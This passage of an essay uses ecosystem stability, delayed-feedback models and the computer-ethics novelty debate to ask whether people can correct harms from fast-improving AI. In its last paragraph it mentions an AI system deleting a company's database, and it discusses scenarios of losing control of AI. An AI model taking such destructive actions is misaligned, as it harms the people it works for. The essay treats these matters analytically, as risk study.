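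Stability also depends on the type of link between species. Allesina and Tang (2011) found in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems* that if every link joins a predator to its prey, the limit on σ√(*SC*) rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the links are a mixture of competition and mutual help, it falls to about 0.61. With *C* at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, a random ecosystem becomes unstable at 40 species, one with the mixture of competition and mutual help at 15, and a predator–prey one at 304. Each predator–prey link adds a negative feedback, since more rabbits lead to more foxes, which lead to fewer rabbits. Two species that help each other add a positive feedback.

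Field data mostly confirm that structure matters more than complexity alone. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found no link between stability and the number of species, connectance or interaction strength. They then shuffled the webs to find out why. Real webs have a few strong interactions and many weak ones. When they replaced this pattern with a normal distribution of interaction strengths, more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted.

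In *Mediating role of food web structure in linking diversity to multidimensional stability*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2025) examined 217 marine food webs and found that the relationship between diversity and stability depended on the kind of stability measured. Webs with more groups of species tended to have a smaller share of the possible feeding links, and these sparser webs withstood simulated die-offs better and recovered more fully within a year. But webs with more groups also tended to recover more slowly from very small disturbances.

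Both teams used models that assume each group's gains and losses balance, so their results can't show that real ecosystems are in balance. Theorists haven't settled the question either. *Higher-order interactions in random Lotka-Volterra communities* (2024) describes later work as shifting May's limit without removing it. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) shows that even some random systems can become more stable as they grow. None of this supports a general rule that complexity makes a system correct itself.

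### Resilience and sudden change

An ecosystem can also recover quickly from small disturbances and still collapse after a large one. In a 1973 paper, the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling defined stability as how quickly a system returns to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as how much disturbance it can absorb before the relationships that hold it together change. A marble in a small, steep-sided cup is stable because it returns quickly to the bottom, but it is not very resilient because a moderate knock sends it out for good.

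Stability and resilience can even conflict. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar, is rare in the forests of eastern Canada for decades and then multiplies and kills most of the mature fir trees. These outbreaks stop fir from crowding out spruce and birch. Psych Safety's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, a summary of Holling's paper, reports that he considered this forest highly unstable and, for that reason, enormously resilient. Fish in the Great Lakes had a much steadier environment, but after intensive fishing reduced the lake sturgeon, herring and whitefish, they did not return to their former numbers even when people fished less.

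Holling also described a small crater lake in Italy that stayed much the same for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. In about 171 BC, the Romans built the Via Cassia nearby and slightly altered the flow of water. The lake suddenly changed and filled with nutrients and algae. Its stability through larger changes would have been a poor guide to the road's effect.

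Ecologists later explained such shifts with feedbacks that hold a lake in one of two states, which Scheffer (2001) describes in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*. In a clear lake, plants anchor the mud and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and fish then stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the tiny animals that would otherwise hide among the plants and graze on the algae. Both sets of feedbacks resist change, including recovery. In the computer model in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States*, a murky lake clears only after people cut pollution far below the level that made it murky.

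Shallow lakes have been the standard example of a sudden shift, but such shifts may be less common in them than ecologists thought. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) studied 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. If lakes had two states, one clear and one murky, two lakes with the same nutrients could be in different states, so nutrients alone should predict the amount of algae poorly, even in averages over several years. But in the 99 lakes with enough data, nutrients explained about 71 per cent of the variation in algae in single years and 84 per cent in five-year averages.

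This is good evidence that most of these lakes respond gradually, though it doesn't rule out sudden shifts in some. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, still treats shallow lakes as the standard case. It describes an experiment in which researchers gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted. Measurements of the water fluctuated more widely as the shift approached.

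### The Gaia hypothesis

The most ambitious claim of self-regulation concerns the whole planet. In the 1960s the English chemist James Lovelock was advising NASA on how to detect life on Mars. He noticed that the Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane. These gases react with each other, so living things must constantly replace them. The Sun has become roughly 30 per cent brighter since the Earth formed, yet the planet has kept liquid water for most of that time. With the American biologist Lynn Margulis, Lovelock proposed in the 1970s that living things regulate the air and climate in ways that keep the planet fit for life. He named the hypothesis Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth.

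The Canadian biochemist W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that natural selection has no way to produce such self-regulation. Selection favours organisms that leave more offspring than their neighbours, and a microbe that spends energy improving the climate helps its neighbours as much as itself. Richard Dawkins added in 1982 that selection could shape a planet only if many planets competed and the failures died out, but the Earth has no offspring and no known competitors.

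Lovelock replied with Daisyworld, a model he published with Andrew Watson in 1983. It describes a planet where only black and white daisies grow, under a sun that slowly brightens.

1. Both kinds grow best at 22.5°C. At a local temperature *T*, their growth rate is 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − *T*)², which falls to zero at 5°C and 40°C.
2. Black daisies absorb sunlight and are warmer than the bare ground. White ones reflect it and are cooler.
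3. While the sun is dim, black daisies are closer to their best temperature, so they spread. A darker planet absorbs more sunlight and warms up.
4. As the sun brightens, black daisies get too hot and white ones replace them. A paler planet reflects more sunlight and cools down.

In the published model, a patch of black daisies is about 10°C warmer than a patch of white ones. When both kinds survive in steady numbers, they must be growing at the same rate, so the black patches are at about 27.5°C and the white at 17.5°C, equally far from the ideal temperature for growth. Both kinds can coexist while the sun's brightness increases by more than 80 per cent. Over that range a bare planet would warm from about 5°C to 51°C, but Daisyworld cools from about 26°C to 19°C. Eventually the sun becomes too bright even for the white daisies, and the temperature jumps when they die.

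Daisyworld answers part of Doolittle's objection, because each daisy benefits only itself and the planet's temperature is a by-product. But Lovelock and Watson chose daisies whose effect on themselves matches their effect on the planet, and an organism can thrive by releasing waste that harms everything else. The model also assumes that daisies always prefer the same temperature. In 1998 two researchers let the daisies evolve to prefer whatever temperature they had, and the regulation broke down. Lovelock and Timothy Lenton replied that living things can adapt only so far, and that regulation returns if the model includes that limit.

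The British oceanographer Toby Tyrrell compared the hypothesis with the evidence in *On Gaia* (2013) and rejected it. He argued that if life kept the planet suitable for itself, it did so badly. Ice ages made much of the land less productive, and a shortage of usable nitrogen limits growth in much of the ocean even though nitrogen makes up most of the air. He thought life and the environment affect each other, but not in a way that generally improves conditions for life. Simberloff says that scientists have almost universally rejected Gaia. That is a fair description of their response to the claim that life manages the planet for its own benefit, but some scientists still defend weaker versions.

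Doolittle later became more sympathetic. In a 2014 paper he argued that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction. For example, life might exist on 1,000 planets and happen to steady the climate on half of them. If its chance of dying out every billion years is 10 per cent on those planets and 60 per cent on the others, it will survive for four billion years on about 328 of the first group and 13 of the second. Life then steadies the climate on 96 per cent of the planets where it survives, although no planet has reproduced.

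Lenton and colleagues argued in 2018 that something similar could happen on a single planet, where arrangements of life that disrupt their own environment soon end and others replace them until one lasts. Both arguments show how regulation could exist without anything aiming at it, but not that the Earth has much of it. A planet with a 10 per cent risk can still fail in the next billion years.

### Oxygen and mass extinctions

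The Earth's history includes changes that living things did not reverse. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in the air as a waste product of cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water. Oxygen was poisonous to many microbes then alive. Ice also spread close to the equator around that time, possibly because oxygen destroyed methane that had kept the planet warm, though scientists still dispute the cause.

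No feedback returned the air to its earlier state after the Great Oxidation. Some microbes retreated to mud and other places without oxygen, and others evolved to use it, which eventually made animals possible. The microbes that lost their habitat gained nothing from the animals that appeared two billion years later, even if the pollution looks beneficial in hindsight. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave few fossils.

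Mass extinctions left clearer evidence. About 252 million years ago, enormous volcanic eruptions in Siberia warmed the planet and removed oxygen from the oceans, and at least four fifths of marine species died out. Complex ecosystems took several million years to recover. About 66 million years ago, an asteroid killed roughly three quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Life as a whole has survived every such disaster, which is strong evidence of resilience in Holling's sense, but the species that replaced the lost ones were mostly new.

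### From ecosystems to technology and AI

Several writers have applied these ideas to technology. Aaron Wildavsky used Holling's term "resilience" in his advice to regulators. May and the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane compared banks to species in a food web in 2011. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each bank had reduced its own risk by spreading its investments. But many had spread them in the same way, so one shock could hurt them all. Thousands of companies that build products on the same few AI models face a similar danger, since a single flaw can reach all of them.

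Lovelock extended Gaia to AI in *Novacene* (2019). He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, but thought they would also need a cool planet and would therefore want to preserve the living things that keep it cool. Even if he was right that they would need a cool planet, they would need plants and microbes more than they would need people, and they might find other ways to cool it.

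The boldest version is an argument about AI and "systemic resilience" that originated in a short post on the forum Hacker News, SharkTheory (2025), in *The Compensation Principle*. The writer, who uses a pseudonym, promised a full paper to follow. The post has no scientific authority, but it states openly what many people assume:

1. In any complex system, whatever works gets reinforced and whatever fails disappears.
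2. Above some level of complexity, this process builds in compensation, so that when one part becomes unstable, others offset it.
3. The Earth and human civilisation have passed that level, as their survival of many near-disasters suggests.
4. AI develops inside this larger system, so an AI dangerous enough to threaten everyone would provoke resistance in proportion to the danger.

SharkTheory concludes that human extinction becomes less likely as the whole system grows more complex, though AI could still do harm.

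Ecology gives little support to the claim about complexity. By the post's own account, nobody can say where the threshold lies, and the best-known threshold in ecology, May's, works in the opposite direction. Stable food webs owe their stability to particular features, such as weak links and opposing effects between predators and prey. Someone who thinks the AI industry is stable would have to find comparable features in it. Some of its strongest links look more like mutual help, since better models attract investment, which pays for more computing power, which produces better models.

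The evidence from near-disasters is also weak. SharkTheory mentions the Cuban missile crisis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and argues that so many escapes would be too improbable without some deep compensating mechanism. But if there were ten such crises, each with a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 35 per cent, which needs no special explanation.

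Selection can correct mistakes, but it needs many units that can fail separately. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes how a slow process that can't be fooled, such as death or bankruptcy, limits the mistakes of a faster one, such as a manager's planning. If one company misjudges what its customers want, it goes bankrupt and others take its place. Civilisation as a whole has no replacement, and Dawkins raised the same objection to Gaia.

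Nature's feedbacks also respond to particular disturbances. When volcanoes add carbon dioxide to the air, the climate warms, rain and heat break down rock faster, and the products of that reaction eventually carry the carbon to the sea floor. SharkTheory cites this as an example of compensation. The process works, but it takes hundreds of thousands of years, which is too slow to protect anyone now living from climate change. The post doesn't identify an equivalent process that would stop a dangerous AI. If the resistance would come from people noticing the danger and acting, it depends on the corrective loop and can fail like any other correction.

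Even a perfect analogy would offer less comfort than it seems to, because an ecosystem can recover without any of its original members. A budworm outbreak kills most of the mature fir trees, but the forest recovers. Similarly, after power looms arrived, the British cloth industry produced more cloth than ever, while the handloom weavers lost their living. An ecologist can reasonably judge a forest by whether it still works as a forest. People want society to keep working too, but they also care about who gets hurt, and laws and rights exist partly to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the whole.

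People, unlike ecosystems, can also foresee harm and agree to prevent it. Governments restricted CFCs before most of the damage had happened. Scheffer, quoted in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *accumulated change courts ecosystem catastrophe*, explains that people who understand a murky lake can sometimes clear it by changing which fish live there. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that in most shallow lakes the amount of algae simply follows the amount of nutrients. If so, a polluted lake of this kind recovers roughly in proportion to how much people clean up the sewage and fertiliser that reach it.

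## How the speed of change affects correction

If the reindeer on St Matthew Island had bred more slowly, the herd would have grown less before food ran short. Harm from technology may work similarly. People who need a year to respond to a harm can probably cope if it doubles every five years, but they might fail if it doubles every four months, even though they are just as competent.

### A correction that arrives late

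In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed an equation for a population that responds to crowding only after a delay, as *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019) recounts:

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(*t*)(1 − *N*(*t* − τ)/*K*)

- *N*(*t*) is the size of the population at time *t*, and d*N*/d*t* is how fast it is changing.
- *r* is the rate at which the population grows when it is not crowded.
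- *K* is the size at which crowding stops growth.
- τ is the delay. Growth today depends on how crowded the population was τ ago.

To apply this to technology, let *N* be the harm done each month, *K* the level at which people's response stops the harm from growing, and τ the time the response takes. Without a delay, the harm rises smoothly to *K* and stays there. With one, the outcome depends on *r* multiplied by τ:

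- If *r*τ is at most 1/e (about 0.37), the harm still approaches *K* smoothly.
- If *r*τ is between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57), the harm overshoots *K*, swings above and below it, and gradually settles.
- If *r*τ is greater than π/2, the harm keeps swinging and never settles.

Both limits come from analyzing small departures from *K*. If *N* = *K*(1 + *u*) and *u* is small, the equation becomes d*u*/d*t* = −*ru*(*t* − τ). A smooth return to *K* has the form *u* = e^(−λ*t*), which solves the equation only if λe^(−λτ) = *r*. The left side can't exceed 1/(eτ), so *r*τ can't exceed 1/e. A steady swing has the form *u* = cos(ω*t*), which first becomes possible when ω = *r* and ωτ = π/2. The response then lags by a quarter of a cycle, so it is strongest when the harm passes through *K*, where no correction is needed.

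Large departures were harder to analyse. In 1955, the British mathematician Edward Wright proved that every such population settles if *r*τ is at most 3/2, and conjectured that the same holds up to π/2 (*Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian*, 2025). *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) completed the proof more than sixty years later.

If the harm doubles every *T* months at first, then *r* = ln 2/*T*, and the harm eventually settles only if the delay is shorter than about 2.27*T*. Suppose people always take 12 months to respond, and compare a harm that doubles every seven months with one that doubles every four:

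| | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| *r*τ with a 12-month delay | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| Result | Overshoots, then settles | Never settles |
| First peak, starting from a low level | About 1.5*K* | About 3.2*K* |
| Longest delay that lets the harm settle | About 16 months | About 9 months |
| Growth in 24 months with no response | About 11-fold | 64-fold |

The people, the response and the delay are the same in both columns. The correction succeeds in one and fails in the other only because the speed of the harm differs.

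This is a toy model, and nobody has shown that harm from AI follows it. Its record in ecology is mixed. Robert May fitted it to the rise and fall of laboratory blowflies, but other modellers objected that Hutchinson had inserted the delay without deriving it from births and deaths, and some versions that do derive it don't produce his cycles. *Relationships between the delayed chemostat and the delayed logistic equation* (2015) warns that such equations can behave differently from the fuller models they are meant to simplify. The model also leaves out irreversible harm, such as deaths at the peak.

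### *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known forecast of overshoot is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows and three colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scholars. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution through feedbacks, many of them delayed. When they assumed no major change in policy, growth continued until resources ran short, and then industry and population declined in the twenty-first century. When they doubled the initial resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

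*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used the insecticide DDT to show why correction can be delayed. It calculated that if the world began to use less DDT in 1970, the amount in ocean fish would keep rising for more than ten years, because the chemical takes so long to travel from fields to the sea and up the food chain.

The economist Robert Solow objected that World3 had no prices, so it left out the response to scarcity that Julian Simon relied on. Researchers at the University of Sussex found that they could postpone the model's collapse indefinitely by having recycling, pollution control and resource discovery improve by a small percentage every year. The forecast therefore depended heavily on assuming that growth compounds but the ability to correct its effects does not.

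In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner reported that thirty years of data had followed the no-change run fairly closely. But that run shows mostly growth over those years, which the critics expected too, so the comparison does little to show whether a collapse will follow.

### How people handle delays

Hutchinson's equation assumes that people react in proportion to the harm, but they can do worse. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, studied a game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A player pays 50 cents a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case owed to a customer. Customers order four cases a week until week 5, and eight a week from then on, but only the retailer sees their orders.

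A single permanent increase in demand should require only a modest adjustment, but the players ran out of beer, ordered more and more, and then had far too much when it all arrived. The brewery's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. Teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

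John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, found that a formula predicted most of the players' decisions:

order = expected demand + α(*S*′ − *S* − β*L*)

Here *S* is the beer in stock, *L* is the beer ordered but not yet delivered, and *S*′ is the total the player wants. The number α is the share of the gap the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the undelivered beer the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, but the average was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the undelivered beer. Sterman compares the players to a diner who is still hungry and so orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past.

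Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When asked to draw what customers had ordered, they drew a large rise and fall that had never happened. People who misread the cause this way will try to forecast demand better, when they should change how they order.

A government could make a similar mistake with a harmful technology. If the harm kept rising before its first law took effect, it might pass a second and then a third, and end up with much stricter rules than it wanted. Sterman thought the trouble among real firms comes from many of them responding to the same shortage without knowing what the others have ordered, not from managers forgetting their own orders. Several governments regulating the same AI companies could be in the same position as those firms.

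These results come from 11 of 48 games, because Sterman discarded those with serious accounting errors. The most extreme games were slightly more likely to have errors, so the average player may have done even worse than these results suggest. But Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly when they played the game repeatedly. That is encouraging for harms that recur, such as plane crashes, but less so for a harm that people face only once.

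### How fast AI is changing

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model should complete half the time. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every 4.7 months.

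METR's original estimate, for models released since 2019, was a doubling about every seven months, but recent estimates are nearer four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. This supports the idea of acceleration, but index points don't translate into a doubling time, so the figure can't be used in Hutchinson's equation.

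All of these numbers are uncertain, and METR's are especially so for the newest models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The real pace of progress can therefore change even when the doubling time stays steady.

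Critics also doubt that the tasks represent real work. Most involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a computer can check the answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could reliably complete grew much more slowly than METR's trend.

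METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addressed the first objection by including longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

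Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure harm. A model that can do longer tasks may do no damage if it behaves as intended and nobody misuses it. Defenders can use it too. Harm could also grow faster than ability, for example if a small improvement let many more criminals carry out an attack that had required an expert.

### How fast laws change

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later, in August 2024, with most of its requirements applying only after that. The European Union's data protection law took 51 months from proposal to adoption. Over 39 months, something grows about 48-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 860-fold if it doubles every four. In Hutchinson's model, people who take 39 months to respond can stabilise a harm only if it takes at least about 17 months to double.

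Legislatures can act much faster when a danger is obvious. In March 2020 the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week of its introduction. A law can also set general duties and let a regulator update the details, so legislators don't have to rewrite it every time a technology improves. Companies, courts and existing agencies may also respond before any new law passes.

However, the time from proposal to law doesn't include the years before a law is proposed or the years between its passage and its enforcement. In the historical cases described earlier, an effective response typically came decades after the first credible warning.

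### Whether correction can speed up too

In Hutchinson's model, a harm that grows faster is no more dangerous if the response speeds up by the same factor. If the growth rate *r* doubles and the response delay τ halves, *r*τ stays the same. AI might speed up the response by helping people detect attacks, repair software and analyse evidence. The disagreement is therefore about which parts of the delay AI can shorten.

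Suppose a response takes 12 months and the harm doubles every 4 months. If analysis takes 8 of those 12 months and AI makes it ten times faster, the delay falls to 4.8 months and *r*τ falls from 2.08 to 0.83, so the harm settles. If analysis takes only 2 months and elections, hearings and appeals take the other 10, the delay falls only to 10.2 months and *r*τ to 1.77, so the harm never settles. AI also can't make an injury that takes thirty years to appear show up sooner, though it might help researchers predict it.

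### The case that faster growth is safer

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can lower the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, even if each new technology is dangerous.

They start with the hazard rate, the chance per year of a catastrophe, and assume that it depends on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk over all time is then:

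*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*

Here δ(*A*) is the hazard rate at each level and d*A*/d*t* is the speed of progress. The chance of survival is e^(−*X*). Dividing by the speed gives the time spent at each level, so faster progress means less exposure to each danger. If humanity needs 50 years to get through a dangerous period with a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent. Getting through it in 25 years lowers the chance to about 2.5 per cent. Stopping progress at a dangerous level would make an eventual catastrophe inevitable. But if no level of technology is safe enough, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

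They expect a safer future because richer societies buy more safety. A number, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, a society that becomes four times richer loses only half as much wellbeing from giving up 1 per cent of its consumption as it would have before. Survival also becomes more valuable because life is better. The hazard rate may therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich, as pollution does on the environmental Kuznets curve.

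In the model's main example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate today is 0.1 per cent, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate doesn't start to fall until about 25 years from now, so correction is slow even in a model that favours growth.

The result depends on several assumptions:

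- Danger comes mainly from having a technology, and less from developing it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total. If running them closer together makes them riskier, faster progress can increase it.
- The technologies and policies that reduce risk speed up along with those that create it.
- Governments choose policies that weigh safety against consumption nearly optimally.
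- γ is greater than 1. Otherwise people never buy enough safety, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.
- Spending more on safety can reduce the hazard without making people poorer than they already are.

The second assumption matters most for AI, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how the result can reverse without it. Suppose technology multiplies the hazard, while safety measures improve only with time, *t*, and divide the hazard by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + *t*, total risk is finite. If it grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, total risk is infinite and nobody survives. Elections, court cases and long-term health studies also depend on the passage of time rather than the level of technology. In the model, policy also adjusts immediately to each new level of technology, which omits the delay that causes failure in Hutchinson's equation.

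Competition weakens the assumption about good policy. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms will race to build human-level AI even when they expect to end up worse off. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier draft, pointed out that even rich countries may spend on dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows that if AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth increases the hazard.

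Some admirers of the argument drop these conditions. 2PM, a business blog, concludes from it in *Strategy* (2026) that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, since growth in their model makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also consider technology as a whole, and accept that speeding up vaccines while slowing dangerous biology may be better than speeding up both. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the speed that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high, so progress could still be too fast.

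### What extra time would buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of running a powerful model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a more powerful one, which accumulates with each improvement. Slowing AI development adds to the first danger and by itself leaves the second unchanged. It makes people safer only if they use the time to learn how to reduce both.

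Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tested this with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. If companies develop AI at full speed, it goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control. A regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1 per cent a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

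Under one policy, a company first uses all its computing power for safety research, then repeats the original path of development. Because computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to repeat the path, instead of half, and can use the rest for safety research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

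Most of the inputs are guesses, so these figures describe a scenario and are not a prediction. The most important guess is the effect of safety research. If it reduces danger at less than 57 per cent of the rate Gan assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk that low and still meet the deadline. Nobody has measured the real rate, so a regulator would have to commit to both limits without knowing whether any company could meet them.

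## Whether AI problems are new in kind or faster versions of old ones

If AI only speeds up familiar harms, people can start with existing remedies and work on applying them sooner, but those remedies may fail however quickly they are applied if some of the harms are new in kind. Philosophers had a similar argument about computers long before large language models existed.

### The dispute over computers

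In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the American philosopher James Moor argued that computers keep creating "policy vacuums", situations in which people can do something new but have no adequate rule about whether they should. He attributed this to computers' "logical malleability". A computer can do anything someone can describe as inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them, so its uses have no obvious limit.

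Writing the missing rule is hard when people don't know what they are dealing with. To protect computer programs, for example, people first had to decide whether a program was the expression of an idea, which copyright traditionally covers, or a process, which patents cover. Moor called this a conceptual muddle and expected more of them as computers became part of institutions. In 1984 American television networks used computers to project the winner of the presidential election while people in more than half the states were still voting. The question shifted from how well computers count votes to what makes an election fair.

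Walter Maner went further than Moor, arguing in *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996) that certain ethical issues would not exist if nobody had invented computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics*, he had noticed in 1976 that the problems in his medical ethics course changed when computers were involved, and that some seemed entirely new. His evidence was that these issues have no satisfactory analogy involving other machines. People usually handle an unfamiliar problem by applying their moral intuitions about a similar, familiar one. When they can't find one, they have to work out new principles.

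Maner gave examples in a later version, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* On 19 September 1989, a hospital computer system in Washington, DC, broke down because its count of the days since 1 January 1900 had reached 32,768, one more than it could store. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but the brakes and engine don't fail when it returns to zero. In another example, a programmer steals half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and collects $6,000 a year, although no customer loses anything worth noticing. The theft would not be profitable if moving half a cent cost more than that.

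Deborah Johnson disagreed with Maner. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, Johnson (2001) called the problems "new species of traditional moral issues". A computer virus lets one person harm thousands of strangers by pressing a few keys, which nobody could do before, but it is wrong for the old reason that it harms people. She added that people could not recognise something as an ethical issue unless it touched on values they already held. Old rules might still not always fit. Lawyers extended property law to software, but they had to choose how to classify it, and in doing so they partly decided what software was.

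Each side could win by choosing how specifically to describe the problem. Using a program to steal half a cent from each of 100,000 accounts is new when described in that detail, but it is also theft, which is thousands of years old. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found none of Maner's cases uncontroversially unique. They warned that making the cases more specific until they seemed unique would produce a theory that no evidence could refute. Johnson's position has the opposite weakness, since a broad enough category will contain any harm.

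People often confused the claim that a technology is unique with the claim that its ethical issues are. Herman Tavani, who reviewed the dispute in 2002, argued that a technology can have unique features without raising any unique ethical issue, according to McKinlay's summary in *Introduction to Cyberethics* (2017). A list of remarkable things that an AI model can do therefore doesn't show that it causes any new kind of problem.

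### Three tests of novelty

The dispute yields three tests that people can apply to a particular problem:

- **Precedent:** has anything caused harm in this way before? Maner's search for an analogy is the best version of this test.
- **Correction:** could existing means of correction, such as courts, competition and inspection, handle the problem in principle, even if they are slow or short of money?
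- **Threshold:** has a familiar harm become so much cheaper, faster or more widespread that people need a different response?

A problem is new in kind if it has no precedent or if existing means of correction can't handle it even in principle. An old problem that crosses a threshold is still an old problem, but the usual ways of handling it will fail. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick give the example of looking up someone you have just met. People have always asked around, but a computer search can be so much more thorough that it becomes a different act.

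American law has treated an easier form of surveillance as a new problem. In 1983 the Supreme Court let police follow a car on public roads with a radio beeper and no warrant. In 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*, it ruled that they generally need a warrant to get records of where someone's phone has been over a week or more. Both methods reveal a person's movements. But following a suspect takes officers and time, which limited how many people the police could follow until phone records removed that limit.

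### A library catalogue or an agent

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that AI belongs with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. These all let people use information that others have gathered, often by compressing it. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and producers know, and a government statistic summarises a population. A large model does something similar with text and images. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is in effect drawing on millions of earlier letter writers.

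Comparing AI to print and markets doesn't make it harmless. Summaries leave things out, and Farrell and colleagues recall that before 2008 central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Print and television also raised justified fears of misinformation. People responded with editors, peer review and libel law for print, and with deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. All of these took sustained effort to create and needed continual revision, and they worked to varying degrees. If the comparison is right, people already know a good deal about what AI will require. Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also treat AI as a tool and object to thinking of it as a separate species.

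Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* that AI is new in kind because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, which makes it an agent and not a tool. A printing press could copy a book but could not write one or decide which to print, so a person made every important choice. He cites Facebook's algorithms in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, which promoted hatred of the Rohingya minority because hateful posts kept people on the site, although no executive had ordered this. Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running Microsoft's consumer AI business, suggested in 2024 that people think of AI as something like a new digital species.

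The two sides use "agent" differently. Farrell and colleagues mean something that builds and revises its own picture of the world and invents new goals, and in March 2025 they judged AI systems "very far" from that. Harari means something that makes decisions nobody specified. AI systems now do this routinely when they choose which files to edit or which websites to visit to finish a task. Farrell and colleagues offer a library catalogue as a comparison, but catalogues don't take actions such as deleting a company's database, as an AI system has done.

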